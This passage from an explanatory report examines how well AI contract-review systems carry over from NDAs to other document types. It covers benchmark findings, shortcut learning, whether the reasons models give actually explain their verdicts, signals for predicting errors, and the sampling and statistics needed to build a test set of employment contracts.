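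Rarity doesn't fully explain which questions are hard. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) compared a small model trained on contracts with five general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On a test set of 24 contracts, the general models had F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.96 for the contract's name, but only 0.25 to 0.48 for its annual value. They scored 0.60 to 0.70 for total value, even though it was rarer in the dataset (23% prevalence, against 33% for annual value). Perhaps contracts more often state their total value outright, while readers have to calculate the annual value from monthly fees or a multi-year price. With so few contracts, each of these scores is based on a small number of answers.

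The effect of clause length may come partly from the scoring rule. Liu and colleagues gave no credit to a model that found the right clause but left out its last sentence, an omission that is more likely with long clauses. On a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words, Gemma 3 12B matched or slightly outperformed GPT-4.1 mini on some of the harder categories, which suggests it was at least finding parts of the right clauses.

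*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tested six models on 119 recent contracts. Each contract had one important clause hidden, and the models had to pick the agreed version from four options. Accuracy was unrelated to the length of the contract or the clause. This is compatible with the result of Liu and colleagues, because the models didn't have to find a clause or copy it out in full. They had to guess what two parties agreed, which is a different skill from reading what the parties wrote. The paper also splits its results by contract type, but with one clause per contract, there are few predictions for any single type.

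An overall score can also stay the same while the errors change. In ContractEval, two open eight-billion-parameter models, one from the DeepSeek series and a compressed version of Qwen3, both had an F1 of 0.475. The DeepSeek model wrongly reported no relevant clause in 10% of cases where one existed, and the Qwen model did so in 31%. If a system's errors changed in this way between NDAs and employment contracts, its F1 would not fall, but lawyers would have to look for missed clauses much more often.

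### Other states and other years

The best evidence on changes of jurisdiction comes from wills, which are not contracts but raise similar problems of matching wording to law. In *Transferring Legal Natural Language Inference Model from a US State to Another*, Kwak, Forte and colleagues fine-tuned a model to judge whether statements in wills were valid, once on wills from Tennessee and once on wills from Idaho. They tested each version on both states, and because each state has its own model, this design can measure both drops. They concluded that a model trained on one state "can be mostly transferred" to another. That wording still allows for a serious fall in performance, and the rest of the paper's title is a question about what makes the transfer so hard.

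Newer models have since taken on the same kind of task without any training for it. Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026), in *Breaking Bureaucracy*, gave ten open models written instructions but no worked examples. The models judged the 17 ContractNLI statements for each NDA, then judged 154 items on Idaho wills and 255 on Tennessee wills. For each item about a will, the model received a statement from the will, a condition and a law, and decided whether the law and condition supported the statement, refuted it or had nothing to do with it. These are the accuracies of five of the models:

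| Model | NDAs | Idaho wills | Tennessee wills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B | 81.2% | 76.6% | 68.5% |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 79.3% | 90.0% | 80.8% |
| Qwen-3.6 35B | 76.0% | 90.3% | 81.8% |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 75.9% | 87.4% | 84.1% |
| Ministral-3 3B | 57.5% | 52.6% | 49.9% |

Gemma-4 26B was the best of the ten models on NDAs and the second worst on the wills of both states. Eight of the ten did better on wills than on NDAs, probably because the wills task is easier. In that task, the model receives the relevant law and a single statement instead of a whole agreement. Because the task and the documents changed together, the differences between the NDA column and the others don't measure the effect of shift alone. But the change in ranking suggests that a model chosen for its results on NDAs may do poorly in other uses.

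All ten models did worse on the Tennessee items than on the Idaho items, by 3 to 13 points and by about 8 on average. The researchers had not trained or prompted them with examples from either state, so the Tennessee items were harder for these models even without any adaptation to Idaho. If a firm developed a system on Idaho wills and its score fell eight points in Tennessee, the cause might therefore be harder items rather than a failure to adapt to Tennessee law. The firm would have to check this with its own system, because the same state may not be harder for a fine-tuned model.

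Qwen-3.6 35B's result on Tennessee wills is a rough real-life example of the unobserved scenario. The model scored nearly six points higher on the wills than on NDAs, but about 15 points below the 96.9% accuracy that Baratov and colleagues cite for an older, much smaller model fine-tuned on Tennessee wills. A firm that saw only Qwen's higher score on wills might not realise how much room for improvement remained. The 15-point gap isn't a target drop in the strict sense, because it compares two different models, one fine-tuned and one prompted.

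Accuracy on a single test may not show where a model has trouble. On Tennessee wills, Qwen-3.5 27B was only one point behind Qwen-3.6 35B in accuracy, but its F1, averaged over the three possible answers, was 58%, compared with 79% for the larger model. It must have done much worse on at least one of the less common answers. A lawyer might care most about those answers, such as the finding that a law refutes a statement in the will.

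There is little evidence on how well models handle changes in contracts over time. *Generative Gap Filling* reports no change in performance across models with different cut-off dates, the dates after which a model's training text ends. This slightly eases the worry that models do well only on contracts they have already read, though most of the models had no published cut-off. The result is little help in judging how models handle a change in a clause's legal meaning, such as when a court ruling makes a common non-compete clause void. A model could still predict perfectly which clause the parties agreed, but give the client the wrong advice about it.

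### Comparisons from outside law

Related training data helped about as much on biomedical text and Twitter posts as on contracts, although scores on contracts were lower. Wang and colleagues tested how well models found the names of things such as chemicals and genes in biomedical research texts. Adding training data from a related collection raised a simple model's F1 from 79.2% to 81.1%. This gain falls between the gains of 1.3 and 2.1 points on contracts. On two collections of Twitter posts, the gains were 0.9 and 2.4 points. The models are old, and this comparison again measures the benefit of extra data rather than a drop in performance.

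For actual drops, the broadest evidence comes from Calderon and colleagues, who tested 18 models on more than 14,000 moves between subject areas. None of their texts were contracts. The results for one fine-tuned model, RoBERTa-large, on four of their seven tasks give an idea of the range:

| Task | Average score on own subject | Average score on other subjects | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
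|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one text supports or contradicts another | 89.3 | 87.8 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Answering questions from encyclopaedia articles | 82.0 | 81.7 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Deciding whether a review is favourable | 95.8 | 92.8 | 13.9 | 19.8 |
| Finding which features a review discusses, and the opinion of each | 73.3 | 49.4 | 35.3 | 32.4 |

The top two tasks are the closest in form to contract review. One is deciding whether one text supports another, which ContractNLI also requires. The other is answering questions about an encyclopaedia article, where some questions have no answer in the article, as in CUAD. On both tasks, performance fell by less than two points on average. The largest fall, about 24 points, was in picking out features and opinions.

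One likely reason is how the researchers assembled the data. For the bottom two tasks they combined datasets built by different people, while for each of the other five they divided a single collection by subject. Differences in difficulty accounted for 75% to 96% of the variation in fine-tuned models' source drops in those five tasks, but only 34% and 27% in the two combined tasks. Calderon and colleagues don't draw this connection, and two tasks are a small sample, but it fits the contract evidence, where ConReader's large fall also came from a move to a dataset with different annotation rules. A firm whose employment contracts come with a new annotation guide should expect results closer to the bottom half of the table than the top.

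Prompted models lost less performance than fine-tuned models when tested on a different subject. The researchers gave GPT-4 four worked examples from one subject area and tested it on another. On the features-and-opinions task, its average score fell from 51.0 to 47.9, while the best fine-tuned model's fell from 74.4 to 47.2. On encyclopaedia questions, though, the fine-tuned model still scored well above GPT-4 on other subjects, by 83.5 to 71.1. GPT-4's worst source drop on the features-and-opinions task, measured against its score on the subject its examples came from, was 28.9 points. Its worst target drop, measured against its score when given examples from the new subject, was only 6.9. Its scores fell mostly because the new reviews were harder, and examples from the right subject would not have helped it much.

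Yuan and colleagues also compared fine-tuned and prompted models on shifted data in BOSS, a 2023 benchmark. Calderon and colleagues class BOSS among tests that use particularly hard examples, and argue that such tests exaggerate the problem if researchers report only the source drop. A hard test set lowers every model's score, including that of a model built for it. The same criticism applies to a vendor or a sceptic who tests a model on the hardest employment contracts available and compares the result with its score on ordinary NDAs.

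GPT-4 is now an old model, and the open models that Baratov and colleagues tested in 2026 can run on consumer hardware without worked examples. Such a system has not been fine-tuned on NDAs, so a drop in performance on a similar document is harder to attribute to the model having learned the source type too well. The prompt can still be too specific to NDAs, for example if a lawyer has told the model to look for a "Recipient".

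This also makes the target drop easier to measure. Instead of training a second model, the firm can write a second set of instructions using a few employment contracts, then test both sets on other employment contracts with known answers. If the new instructions score 80 and the old ones 78, as in the invented example at the start of this section, rewriting the prompt has recovered two of the twelve points.

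## Why the failures are hard to foresee

A firm without labelled employment contracts can't calculate either drop. It has to judge from evidence such as the system's score on NDAs, its knowledge of what contracts usually contain, a few trial questions, and the reasons the system gives for its answers. Each of these can make the move to employment contracts look safer than it is.

### Equal scores from different cues

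Imagine two programs that find the confidentiality duty in a contract. Finder A looks for a sentence that forbids someone to disclose information. Finder B looks for a heading that contains the word "confidential" and returns the first sentence beneath it. The firm tests both on 100 NDAs, all of which have such a heading, and later on 100 employment contracts, 60 of which put the duty under a heading such as "Conduct":

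| Contracts | Finder A is right | Finder B is right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 NDAs | 95 | 95 |
| 40 employment contracts with a "confidential" heading | 38 | 38 |
| 60 employment contracts with another heading | 55 | 0 |

On employment contracts, Finder A scores 93% and Finder B 38%, but the firm could not have predicted this gap from their NDA scores. Testing on a few oddly drafted NDAs wouldn't have helped much either. The gap equals the share of contracts with another heading multiplied by the difference between the finders' success rates on those contracts, which is about 92 points. If 60% of contracts have another heading, the scores differ by 55 points, but if only 2% do, they differ by less than two, which is too little to notice in a test of 100 contracts.

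Finder B relies on a *shortcut*, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the source documents but isn't what makes it right. The wider problem is *underspecification*, in which several different rules fit the training and test data, so the data can't show which one the system has learned. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues popularised the term in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They repeatedly trained models on the same data by the same procedure, changing details such as the random starting values. The models did equally well on ordinary tests but differed on tests of particular weaknesses. Their examples came from fields such as medical imaging, not contracts.

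Researchers have found models using shortcuts in a task close to contract review. Fodor's *Line Goes Up?* (2025) reviews a study in which BERT models had to decide whether one text supports another, as in ContractNLI. The models relied mostly on surface features, such as the words "all" and "some", and did badly on problems where those features did not help. Longformer's poor result on new clause types in Xu and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern, but the models also differed in design, so different cues may not fully explain the result.

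All of these models are small and fine-tuned. Large prompted models have less opportunity to pick up a shortcut peculiar to the firm's NDAs, and there is some evidence that they don't depend on one obvious cue. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) replaced the citations in extracts from US court opinions with invented ones, which altered about 10% of the text. The models identified what the cited case had decided almost as well as before, so they were probably not just recalling it by name. The paper calls this result encouraging but not conclusive, and the test rules out only one cue.

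Current models also tend to make the same mistakes, which counts against the idea that each has learned its own arbitrary rule. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) wrote questions about invented vocabularies and withheld the definitions. DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra missed, compared with an expected 29% if their errors were unrelated. But two models trained on similar text could share either a shortcut or a sound rule. The overlap makes surprises less likely when the firm swaps one model for another, but the firm still can't use it to predict how either will handle a heading such as "Conduct".

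### What contracts usually say

A model trained on many contracts has, in effect, learned what contracts usually say. This helps when it reviews a typical contract, but lawyers often read a contract to find the parts that are unusual.

In *Generative Gap Filling*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman measured how well models can predict contract terms they can't see. Their first study used three real contracts from US court files: a talent agency's agreement with a musician, a law firm's fee agreement with an injured worker, and a supply agreement for plastic bottles. They hid a clause in each, described a dispute the clause would settle, and asked readers to choose among four outcomes. In the musician's contract, the question was whether the agency could keep its commission after an injury forced the musician to cancel a show. The hidden clause allowed this unless the agency's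 gross negligence had caused the cancellation.

Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, chose the right outcome 88% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The 465 members of the public who took part were right 55% of the time, and the 48 lawyers and judges were right 59% of the time.

Three contracts are a narrow basis for a general claim, so Arbel and Hoffman repeated the exercise with the 119 recent commercial contracts described earlier. The models averaged 87%, but results varied with the type of contract or provision:

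| Type | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Promissory notes | 98% |
| Securities and subscription agreements | 96% |
| Credit facilities | 95% |
| Employment agreements | 76% |
| Registration rights (an investor's right to have shares registered for public sale) | 67% |
| Indemnification | 61% |

The scores are high for documents that lawyers copy closely from templates and low for terms that parties tend to negotiate. Employment agreements are in the lower half, though the percentages for individual types are rough.

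The researchers then had a model sort the hidden clauses by whether they followed the usual market or legal rule. The six models predicted 93.6% of the usual clauses correctly and 59.8% of the unusual ones. These figures imply that 22 of the 119 clauses (18%) were unusual, and that they accounted for 53 of the 90 errors. All six models were wrong about the same five contracts, each of which reversed a usual rule. One was a licence that let the licensee pass its rights on to anyone without the licensor's consent. The sorting may contain mistakes, and Arbel and Hoffman treat it as suggestive.

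They also went back to their first three contracts to see how much the models had used the text. When the models saw only a contract's title, accuracy fell from 88% to 68%. When the researchers redrafted the contracts to favour the other party, accuracy fell to 60%. Removing the text left the models barely better than chance on the musician's contract, but didn't lower accuracy at all on the fee agreement or the bottle contract. A model would score the same on a test made up of contracts like those two whether or not it had seen their text.

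Similar contracts are good evidence of what a missing clause says, and a model is right to use them. Predicting a hidden term well therefore doesn't show that a model misreads a visible one. The finding applies most directly to systems that search a contract and pass only selected passages to the model. When Wu and Xiao ran such searches on CUAD contracts, the selected passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time. Otherwise, the model had to answer without the definition, even though it was in the contract.

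### Unusual terms that the model can see

The best current models nearly always follow an unusual meaning for a word if the prompt states it briefly and explicitly. Wu and Xiao tested models on 1,244 items in which the prompt gives a familiar word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning in 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra in 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in only 63.0%.

Contracts were harder. In one CUAD agreement, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. The question was whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. GPT-5.6 Terra answered correctly only when given the definition. Across 1,500 such questions, supplying the definition raised its accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. This corrected 163 of the 320 errors but introduced 83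 new ones, leaving 240.

Many of those 240 may not be misreadings. A model wrote the questions and the answer key, and when two other models checked 20 of the CUAD questions, they both accepted the stored answer for only 13. Some definitions also depend on other parts of the contract, in one case a redacted exhibit. The sample also contained extra hard questions. On the ordinary public tasks, adding definitions made little difference, changing F1 for finding CUAD clauses by at most 0.3 points and accuracy on ContractNLI by at most 1.1 points.

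Evidence from outside law suggests that the risk depends on the task. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established what each model believed about a topic, then gave it passages that agreed or disagreed with that belief. Disagreement had little effect when a model only had to copy out the sentence containing the answer, but every model did worse when it had to work out an answer from the passage, even though the instructions told it to ignore its own beliefs. GPT-5.2's score was about 31 points lower for implausible passages than for passages it agreed with. By analogy, a contract model might easily find an unusual clause and then misjudge its effect. The analogy is imperfect because some of the implausible passages, such as one that blamed a dance party for the grooves on a moon of Mars, were much harder to believe than an unusual licence term.

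Nearby text can also affect how a model applies a definition. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) examined one model and found that a single later sentence could preserve, weaken or reverse the effect of a new meaning given earlier. In a long contract, many sentences separate the definitions from the clauses that use them, and some of these sentences use the defined words in their everyday sense. It is not yet known whether these intervening sentences have the same effect.

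A newer result suggests that the influence of prior belief may be small. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested models on turning structured data into sentences, with some of the data altered to make it false. Sentences written from false data scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale when Kimi K3 was the judge. The effect was three to four times larger with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as judge, but still at most 0.2 points. The task is more like copying than legal judgment, so the result fits Sun and colleagues' finding that simple extraction suffers little.

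A firm can most safely predict that a strong model will find an explicit unusual term if it is given the whole contract. It is harder to predict whether the model will apply that term correctly to new facts.

### One success as evidence of another

Someone who sees a junior colleague explain a difficult indemnity correctly can reasonably assume that the colleague can also read a notice period. People tend to reason the same way about language models. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this pattern the *human generalization function*, meaning how a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly changes after they see its answer to another.

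One survey measured how people use a model's answer to one question to predict its performance on another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The 18,972 examples covered 79 kinds of task, from arithmetic to law. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the estimate didn't change, so people don't treat every success as evidence of general ability. They do generalise between questions that look related, and those generalisations can be wrong. Llama 2 70B, for instance, correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a football match but failed a nearly identical problem.

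When users infer from a model's success on one task that it can do another, a better model can be less accurate in use. The following example adapts one from the researchers to contracts. An old system answers 100 questions about governing law correctly and can do nothing else. A new one answers those correctly, along with 100 about renewal dates, but fails on 100 about the notice needed to stop a renewal. A lawyer uses the old system only for governing law, where it is always right. She sees the new one handle renewal dates, assumes it can handle notice periods, and uses it for all three. It is right on 200 of 300 questions, or 67%, although it matches or beats the old system on every question. Whether the firm is worse off depends on whether the harm from the 100 wrong answers outweighs the benefit of the 100 extra right ones.

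To measure this harm, Vafa and colleagues trained a small model to predict people's beliefs about whether a language model will answer correctly, then scored those beliefs against the real answers of eight language models. The score weights relying on a wrong answer α times as heavily as passing up a right one, so a user should rely on a model only when they believe its chance of success is at least α / (1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α is 1, meaning both mistakes matter equally, and 99% when α is 99. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight at the 50% threshold (0.569) and lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379). However, the best score at the 99% threshold was only 0.392, and the researchers estimated all these scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The claim that more capable models are worse for cautious users therefore rests on a very small difference.

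In a second 2024 study, *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in *Nature*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested several generations of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Newer models were right more often but still made mistakes on questions that people considered easy. They also gave wrong answers where older models had avoided answering, and people who checked the answers often failed to notice the errors.

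These models are now several generations old, but the masking experiment gives a small, more recent example with contracts. In the bottle dispute, the manufacturer made the extra bottles the buyer had forecast it would need, and the buyer then refused to take them. In 84 runs, the 2026 models correctly chose the answer that the buyer had to pay. They then had to say at what price. The hidden clause let the manufacturer choose between the current market price and the cost of materials plus storage. All 84 runs got the price wrong, and 81 of them chose the one stated at the start of the contract. Human participants did much better on the price question. A lawyer who had seen only the models' first answer would have had little reason to expect them to get the second wrong.

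In the same experiment, human difficulty was a poor predictor of model difficulty. Members of the public did worst on the musician's contract, with 32% correct, while the leading models scored above 90% on it. The models did worst on the bottle agreement, where they did no better than the public. The experiment covered only three disputes and required the models to predict hidden text, so we can't infer from it how often this mismatch occurs in ordinary review.

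The main weakness of this research is that people usually see more than one answer before they rely on a system. In the survey, participants made each judgment after seeing a single response from a model they knew nothing about. A lawyer who has checked fifty employment clauses has much better evidence, and may have learned that the model handles notice periods poorly. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge both limits and expect people's judgments to change with experience. But that experience may no longer apply when the firm changes its model or moves to another document type.

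### Reasons that may not explain the verdict

A model can also give reasons, typically by quoting the clause it says it relied on. If the verdict really depended on that clause, a lawyer could use the explanation to predict the model's verdict on a different contract. But even if Finder B quoted the confidentiality duty perfectly, a lawyer couldn't tell from the quotation that it had found the duty by its heading.

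In *Cited but Not Consulted*, an October 2026 audit, Sadhu, Arora and Seth tested whether models' verdicts depend on the legal authority they name. The contract part used 30 NDAs from ContractNLI and six open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered two yes/no questions about each NDA: whether it requires notice when the law compels disclosure, and whether it forbids solicitation. The model had to reason step by step and name the clause it used. It named the clause from the first question in 70% to 100% of cases, but its verdict changed between the questions in only 43% to 50%.

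That figure is hard to interpret because the two questions have different correct answers in only 12 of the 30 contracts. A perfect reader would change its verdict in 40% of cases, slightly less often than these models did. The 12 contracts are a better test because the verdict should change in all of them. The models' verdicts changed in 50% to 67% of usable cases from those contracts.

Even this shortfall could be the result of ordinary mistakes. If a model answers each question correctly with probability *a*, and its errors on the two are independent, its verdict changes when both answers are right or both are wrong:

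P(change) = a² + (1 − a)²

Three of the six models had an accuracy of 76.7%, so they should change their verdicts in 64% of cases. Each did so in 8 of the 12 contracts, or 67%. The least accurate model, at 57.7%, should change its verdict in 51% of cases and did so in 5 of 10. This calculation assumes that a model is equally accurate on both questions, but it shows that the contract results can be explained without a special gap between reasons and verdicts. The results do show that a model can name the right clause and still give the wrong answer, so the named clause is little help in spotting errors.

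The audit's experiment on court decisions is cleaner. Sadhu and colleagues gave models an extract from a US opinion and asked which of five statements matched the holding of the case it cited. They then replaced the case's name with "Doe v. Roe" and changed nothing else. No model changed more than 22% of its answers, and one changed none. The name was evidently unnecessary for most answers, even if a model would have mentioned it when explaining its choice. This may be harmless, since the rest of the extract may have been enough to identify the holding.

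The models also changed 14% to 23% of their verdicts on human-rights cases when the researchers rephrased the question without changing its meaning. Zhang and colleagues give an example from an NDA in which a model no longer answered correctly when the question was asked differently. Some verdicts therefore depend on details of wording that no lawyer would expect to see in an explanation.

The contract test used one pair of questions and no model above 14 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about the systems most firms would buy. A 70-billion-parameter model changed its verdict more often than any other on US Supreme Court cases (77%), but was in the middle of the range on human-rights cases (40%). The reasons a model gives still help a lawyer check an individual answer, because the lawyer can read the quoted clause, but they are much weaker evidence of how the system will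 behave on a contract it hasn't seen.

### What firms can still predict

Performance on new data is still often predictable. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of hundreds of image classifiers on familiar and shifted data. On many datasets, the two accuracies had a nearly linear relationship after rescaling, so models that did better on familiar images did predictably better on shifted ones, but this pattern did not hold for some shifts.

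In tests on contracts and wills, model rankings held under some shifts but not others. Baratov and colleagues found that the five models in the table above ranked similarly on wills from Idaho and Tennessee, where the task was the same. Their rankings differed between NDAs and wills, where both the task and the documents changed. Xu and colleagues tested five models, and all except Longformer ranked in almost the same order on familiar and new clause types.

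A line of this kind could help a firm choose between models for employment contracts. But to draw it, someone must first test several models on labelled employment contracts, which is the work the firm hoped to avoid. The line also predicts only average recall. The system in the earlier example had an average recall of 78% but found only 30% of the clauses for its two hard questions. If one of those questions concerns non-compete clauses, the firm will miss most of them even if the line correctly predicts the 78% average.

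Predicting individual errors requires a score for each question. Wu and Xiao obtained one from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which read each question without the contract's definition and assigned a probability to each of the four answers. The risk score is

R = 1 − (probability assigned to the correct answer)

They scored 6,529 questions from 303 CUAD contracts, divided them into five groups by risk, and gave GPT-5.6 Terra 300 questions from each group. Terra got 1.0% wrong in the lowest-risk group and 52.3% wrong in the highest. The two highest-risk groups held 23% of the questions and an estimated 66% of the errors, so the small model was good at predicting which questions a larger one would find hard.

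The formula uses the correct answer, so a firm can use it to pick out difficult questions from a labelled test set, but not to assess a clause in a contract that nobody has reviewed. Even in the highest-risk group, the larger model got nearly half the questions right.

Wrong answers are much harder to predict without the answer key. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. For DeepSeek V4 Flash on the invented vocabularies, both its stated confidence and its consistency over ten attempts gave about 0.62, while the small model with the answer key reached 0.85. On familiar words with new meanings, consistency fell to 0.56 and stated confidence to 0.46, slightly worse than chance. The model often repeated the same mistake when asked again.

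Supplying the missing text made confidence scores more informative. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, reports its own confidence. On the CUAD questions, the AUROC of its confidence scores was 0.64 without the definition and 0.87 with a short explanation drawn from the contract. The explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so part of the improvement may be due to there being different errors to detect. A firm would still have more reason to use a confidence score when the system has seen the definitions and schedules.

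Agreement between different models may be a better guide. In the 119-contract study, all six models chose the right answer for 87 contracts and the same wrong answer for two. Trusting only unanimous answers would have covered 89 contracts with 98% accuracy. On the other 30, the models' answers were right about 57% of the time. In both unanimous mistakes, the hidden clause reversed a usual rule. This is a strong result for a method that needs no answer key, but the models were choosing a hidden clause from four options, and agreement may work differently when they read visible clauses.

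Arbel and Hoffman also tried to identify difficult contracts in advance by screening them with two weaker models. They recorded their plan before running the test. The screening worked once and failed once, with no reliable gain overall.

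## Building a test for the new document type

A test of a few dozen employment contracts can show whether the NDA system's overall accuracy has fallen by ten points, but usually can't show how the system handles a rare clause. The firm should therefore decide what it wants to know before it pays anyone to label contracts. At CUAD's valuation of about $3,900 per contract, labelling 31 contracts for 41 kinds of clause would cost about $120,000.

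### Questions and the cost of each error

The firm takes the questions from the list of differences between the two document types. For each question, it writes down what happens if the system misses a clause, and what happens if the system reports a clause that isn't there.

Suppose that some employment contracts promise a year's pay on dismissal. A lawyer can rule out a false report of such a clause with five minutes of reading, but a missed clause could cost the client a year's salary. The test should therefore measure recall for this clause, and the firm should set the lowest recall it would accept before seeing any results. Plain accuracy may be enough for a question on governing law, where both kinds of error may be easy to fix.

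### Choosing the contracts

The firm should draw contracts at random from those the system will actually review, not from a folder of good examples. It should also record which template each contract came from, because twenty contracts that differ only in the employee's name and salary are little more informative than one.

Random sampling works badly for rare clauses. If 5% of contracts have a severance clause, the firm would have to read about 1,200 contracts to find 60 that have one. The usual solution is to oversample contracts likely to have the clause, then weight the results so that the likely and unlikely groups each count in proportion to their real share of contracts.

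Imagine a collection of 1,000 employment contracts, of which 100 contain the word "severance". The firm samples 30 contracts from each group:

| Group | Contracts | Sampled | Contracts each one represents | Have the clause | System finds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "severance" | 100 | 30 | 3.3 | 24 | 21 |
| Doesn't contain it | 900 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 0 |

The system found 21 of the 25 clauses in the sample, a recall of 84%. But it missed the only clause in the second group, which represents 30 contracts in the full collection. With weights, the system found about 70 of 110 clauses, a recall of 64%. If it had found that clause, the weighted recall would have been 91%. The firm can't rely on a figure that depends so heavily on one contract, so it should sample more of the second group or search for more ways of wording the promise. It should also keep a plain random sample for measuring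 overall accuracy, since unequal weights make that estimate less precise.

Sometimes the collection has no examples of a particular error. Malik and colleagues dealt with this by rewriting passages to break a guideline. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) describes doing this on a larger scale: language models wrote contradictions into contracts from CUAD and ContractNLI, and experts checked them. Altered contracts can show whether a system can catch a given defect, but the firm should leave them out of its estimate of everyday accuracy.

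### Labelling and settling disagreements

Two lawyers should answer every question without seeing each other's answers or the system's. According to *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), many studies of legal language processing use only one annotator or don't report agreement between annotators. If only one lawyer answers, that lawyer's mistakes count as errors by the system, and nobody can tell how many there are.

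A common measure of agreement is Cohen's *kappa*, which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa can be low for rare clauses even when the lawyers nearly always agree. Suppose two lawyers each find a severance clause in 5 of 100 contracts, and they agree on 3 of them. They give the same answer for 96 contracts, but chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.58. If each had found the clause in half the contracts, the same 96% agreement would give a kappa of 0.92. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) reports a similar case in medicine. Experts agreed on 75% of a set of simple questions, but kappa was 0.34 because most of the answers were negative. The firm should also look at the disagreements. In the severance example, both lawyers found the clause in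 only three of the seven contracts where at least one did, which is a good reason to rewrite the instructions.

A third, more senior lawyer can decide the disputed items and should record why the first two disagreed. In the myeloma study, 39% of the disagreements that went to an adjudicator were between equivalent answers, and only 8% were clinically significant. If contract reviewers disagree in similar ways, a firm could remove many disagreements by stating which answers count as equivalent.

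Annotators will still disagree about some labels. *Mining Legal Arguments* describes three types of argument that annotators could not label consistently, even after extensive pilot work. If two employment lawyers still disagree about whether a clause is enforceable, the firm should report that question separately, because a system's answer can't be simply right or wrong.

Before anyone adjusts the system, the firm should divide the labelled contracts into a development set and a final set. All contracts from one template should go into the same set. The engineer can use the development set as often as necessary, but should use the final set only after the prompt, model and settings are fixed. If the engineer rewrites the prompt after a poor result on the final set, the firm needs new contracts to test the revised system.

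### How many contracts are enough

Suppose the system is right on 27 of 30 contracts. Its score is 90%, but its accuracy on all employment contracts could plausibly be well below or above that. The *Wilson interval* gives a range for the true accuracy. For an observed score *p* on *n* independent items, the 95% interval is

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

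If a system gets 27 out of 30 test items right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 74% to 97%. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (Tekin, 2026) gives the same example. A firm that requires 90% accuracy can't tell from this result whether the system qualifies. With 54 out of 60, the score is still 90%, but the interval narrows to about 80% to 95%.

Detecting a source drop takes more data, because the scores on both document types are uncertain. To detect a fall from accuracy *p₁* to accuracy *p₂*, the firm needs this many independent judgments for each type, where a judgment is one answer to one question about one contract:

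n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, a four-in-five chance of detecting a real fall of this size. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the result is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200 judgments per type. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes this calculation.

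Seventeen answers about one contract aren't independent, however. If a scan is poor or the contract defines "Company" oddly, the system may get several of them wrong for the same reason. Let *m* be the number of questions per contract and ρ the *within-contract correlation*, which is 0 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if they are always all right or all wrong together. The firm must then multiply the number of judgments by

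1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 17 questions and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.6. The firm needs about 520 judgments per type, which means 31 contracts:

| Within-contract correlation | Judgments per type | Contracts per type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 520 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 1,800 | 106 |

The 0.1 figure is an assumption that the firm should check on its development set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions tripled the margin of error on DROP, a general reading test. DROP has about 16 questions per passage, so this implies a correlation of roughly 0.5. On RACE-H, another reading test, the margin grew by only 10%, which implies a correlation of about 0.1.

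The firm may need fewer employment contracts if it already has a large NDA test set. If it has 123 labelled NDAs, as many as ContractNLI's official test set, and the correlation is still 0.1, about 21 employment contracts would be enough to detect the ten-point fall.

Measuring a target drop is more efficient, because the firm can test the NDA version and the employment version on the same employment contracts. Comparing the two versions question by question cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a difference between 80% and 90% takes about 100 independent judgments instead of 200. Detecting the two-point target drop in the earlier example would still take more than 3,000. The firm may not need to detect so small a drop, since a much smaller test could show that a purpose-built version would gain less than, say, ten points.

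Splitting the results by question leaves only 31 judgments for each of the 17 questions, so each question's interval is about as wide as the one for 27 out of 30. It also makes false alarms more likely. If the firm tests every question for a fall at the 5% level, it has about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent and nothing has really changed. *evalci* includes corrections for this, which require stronger evidence from each test when there are many.

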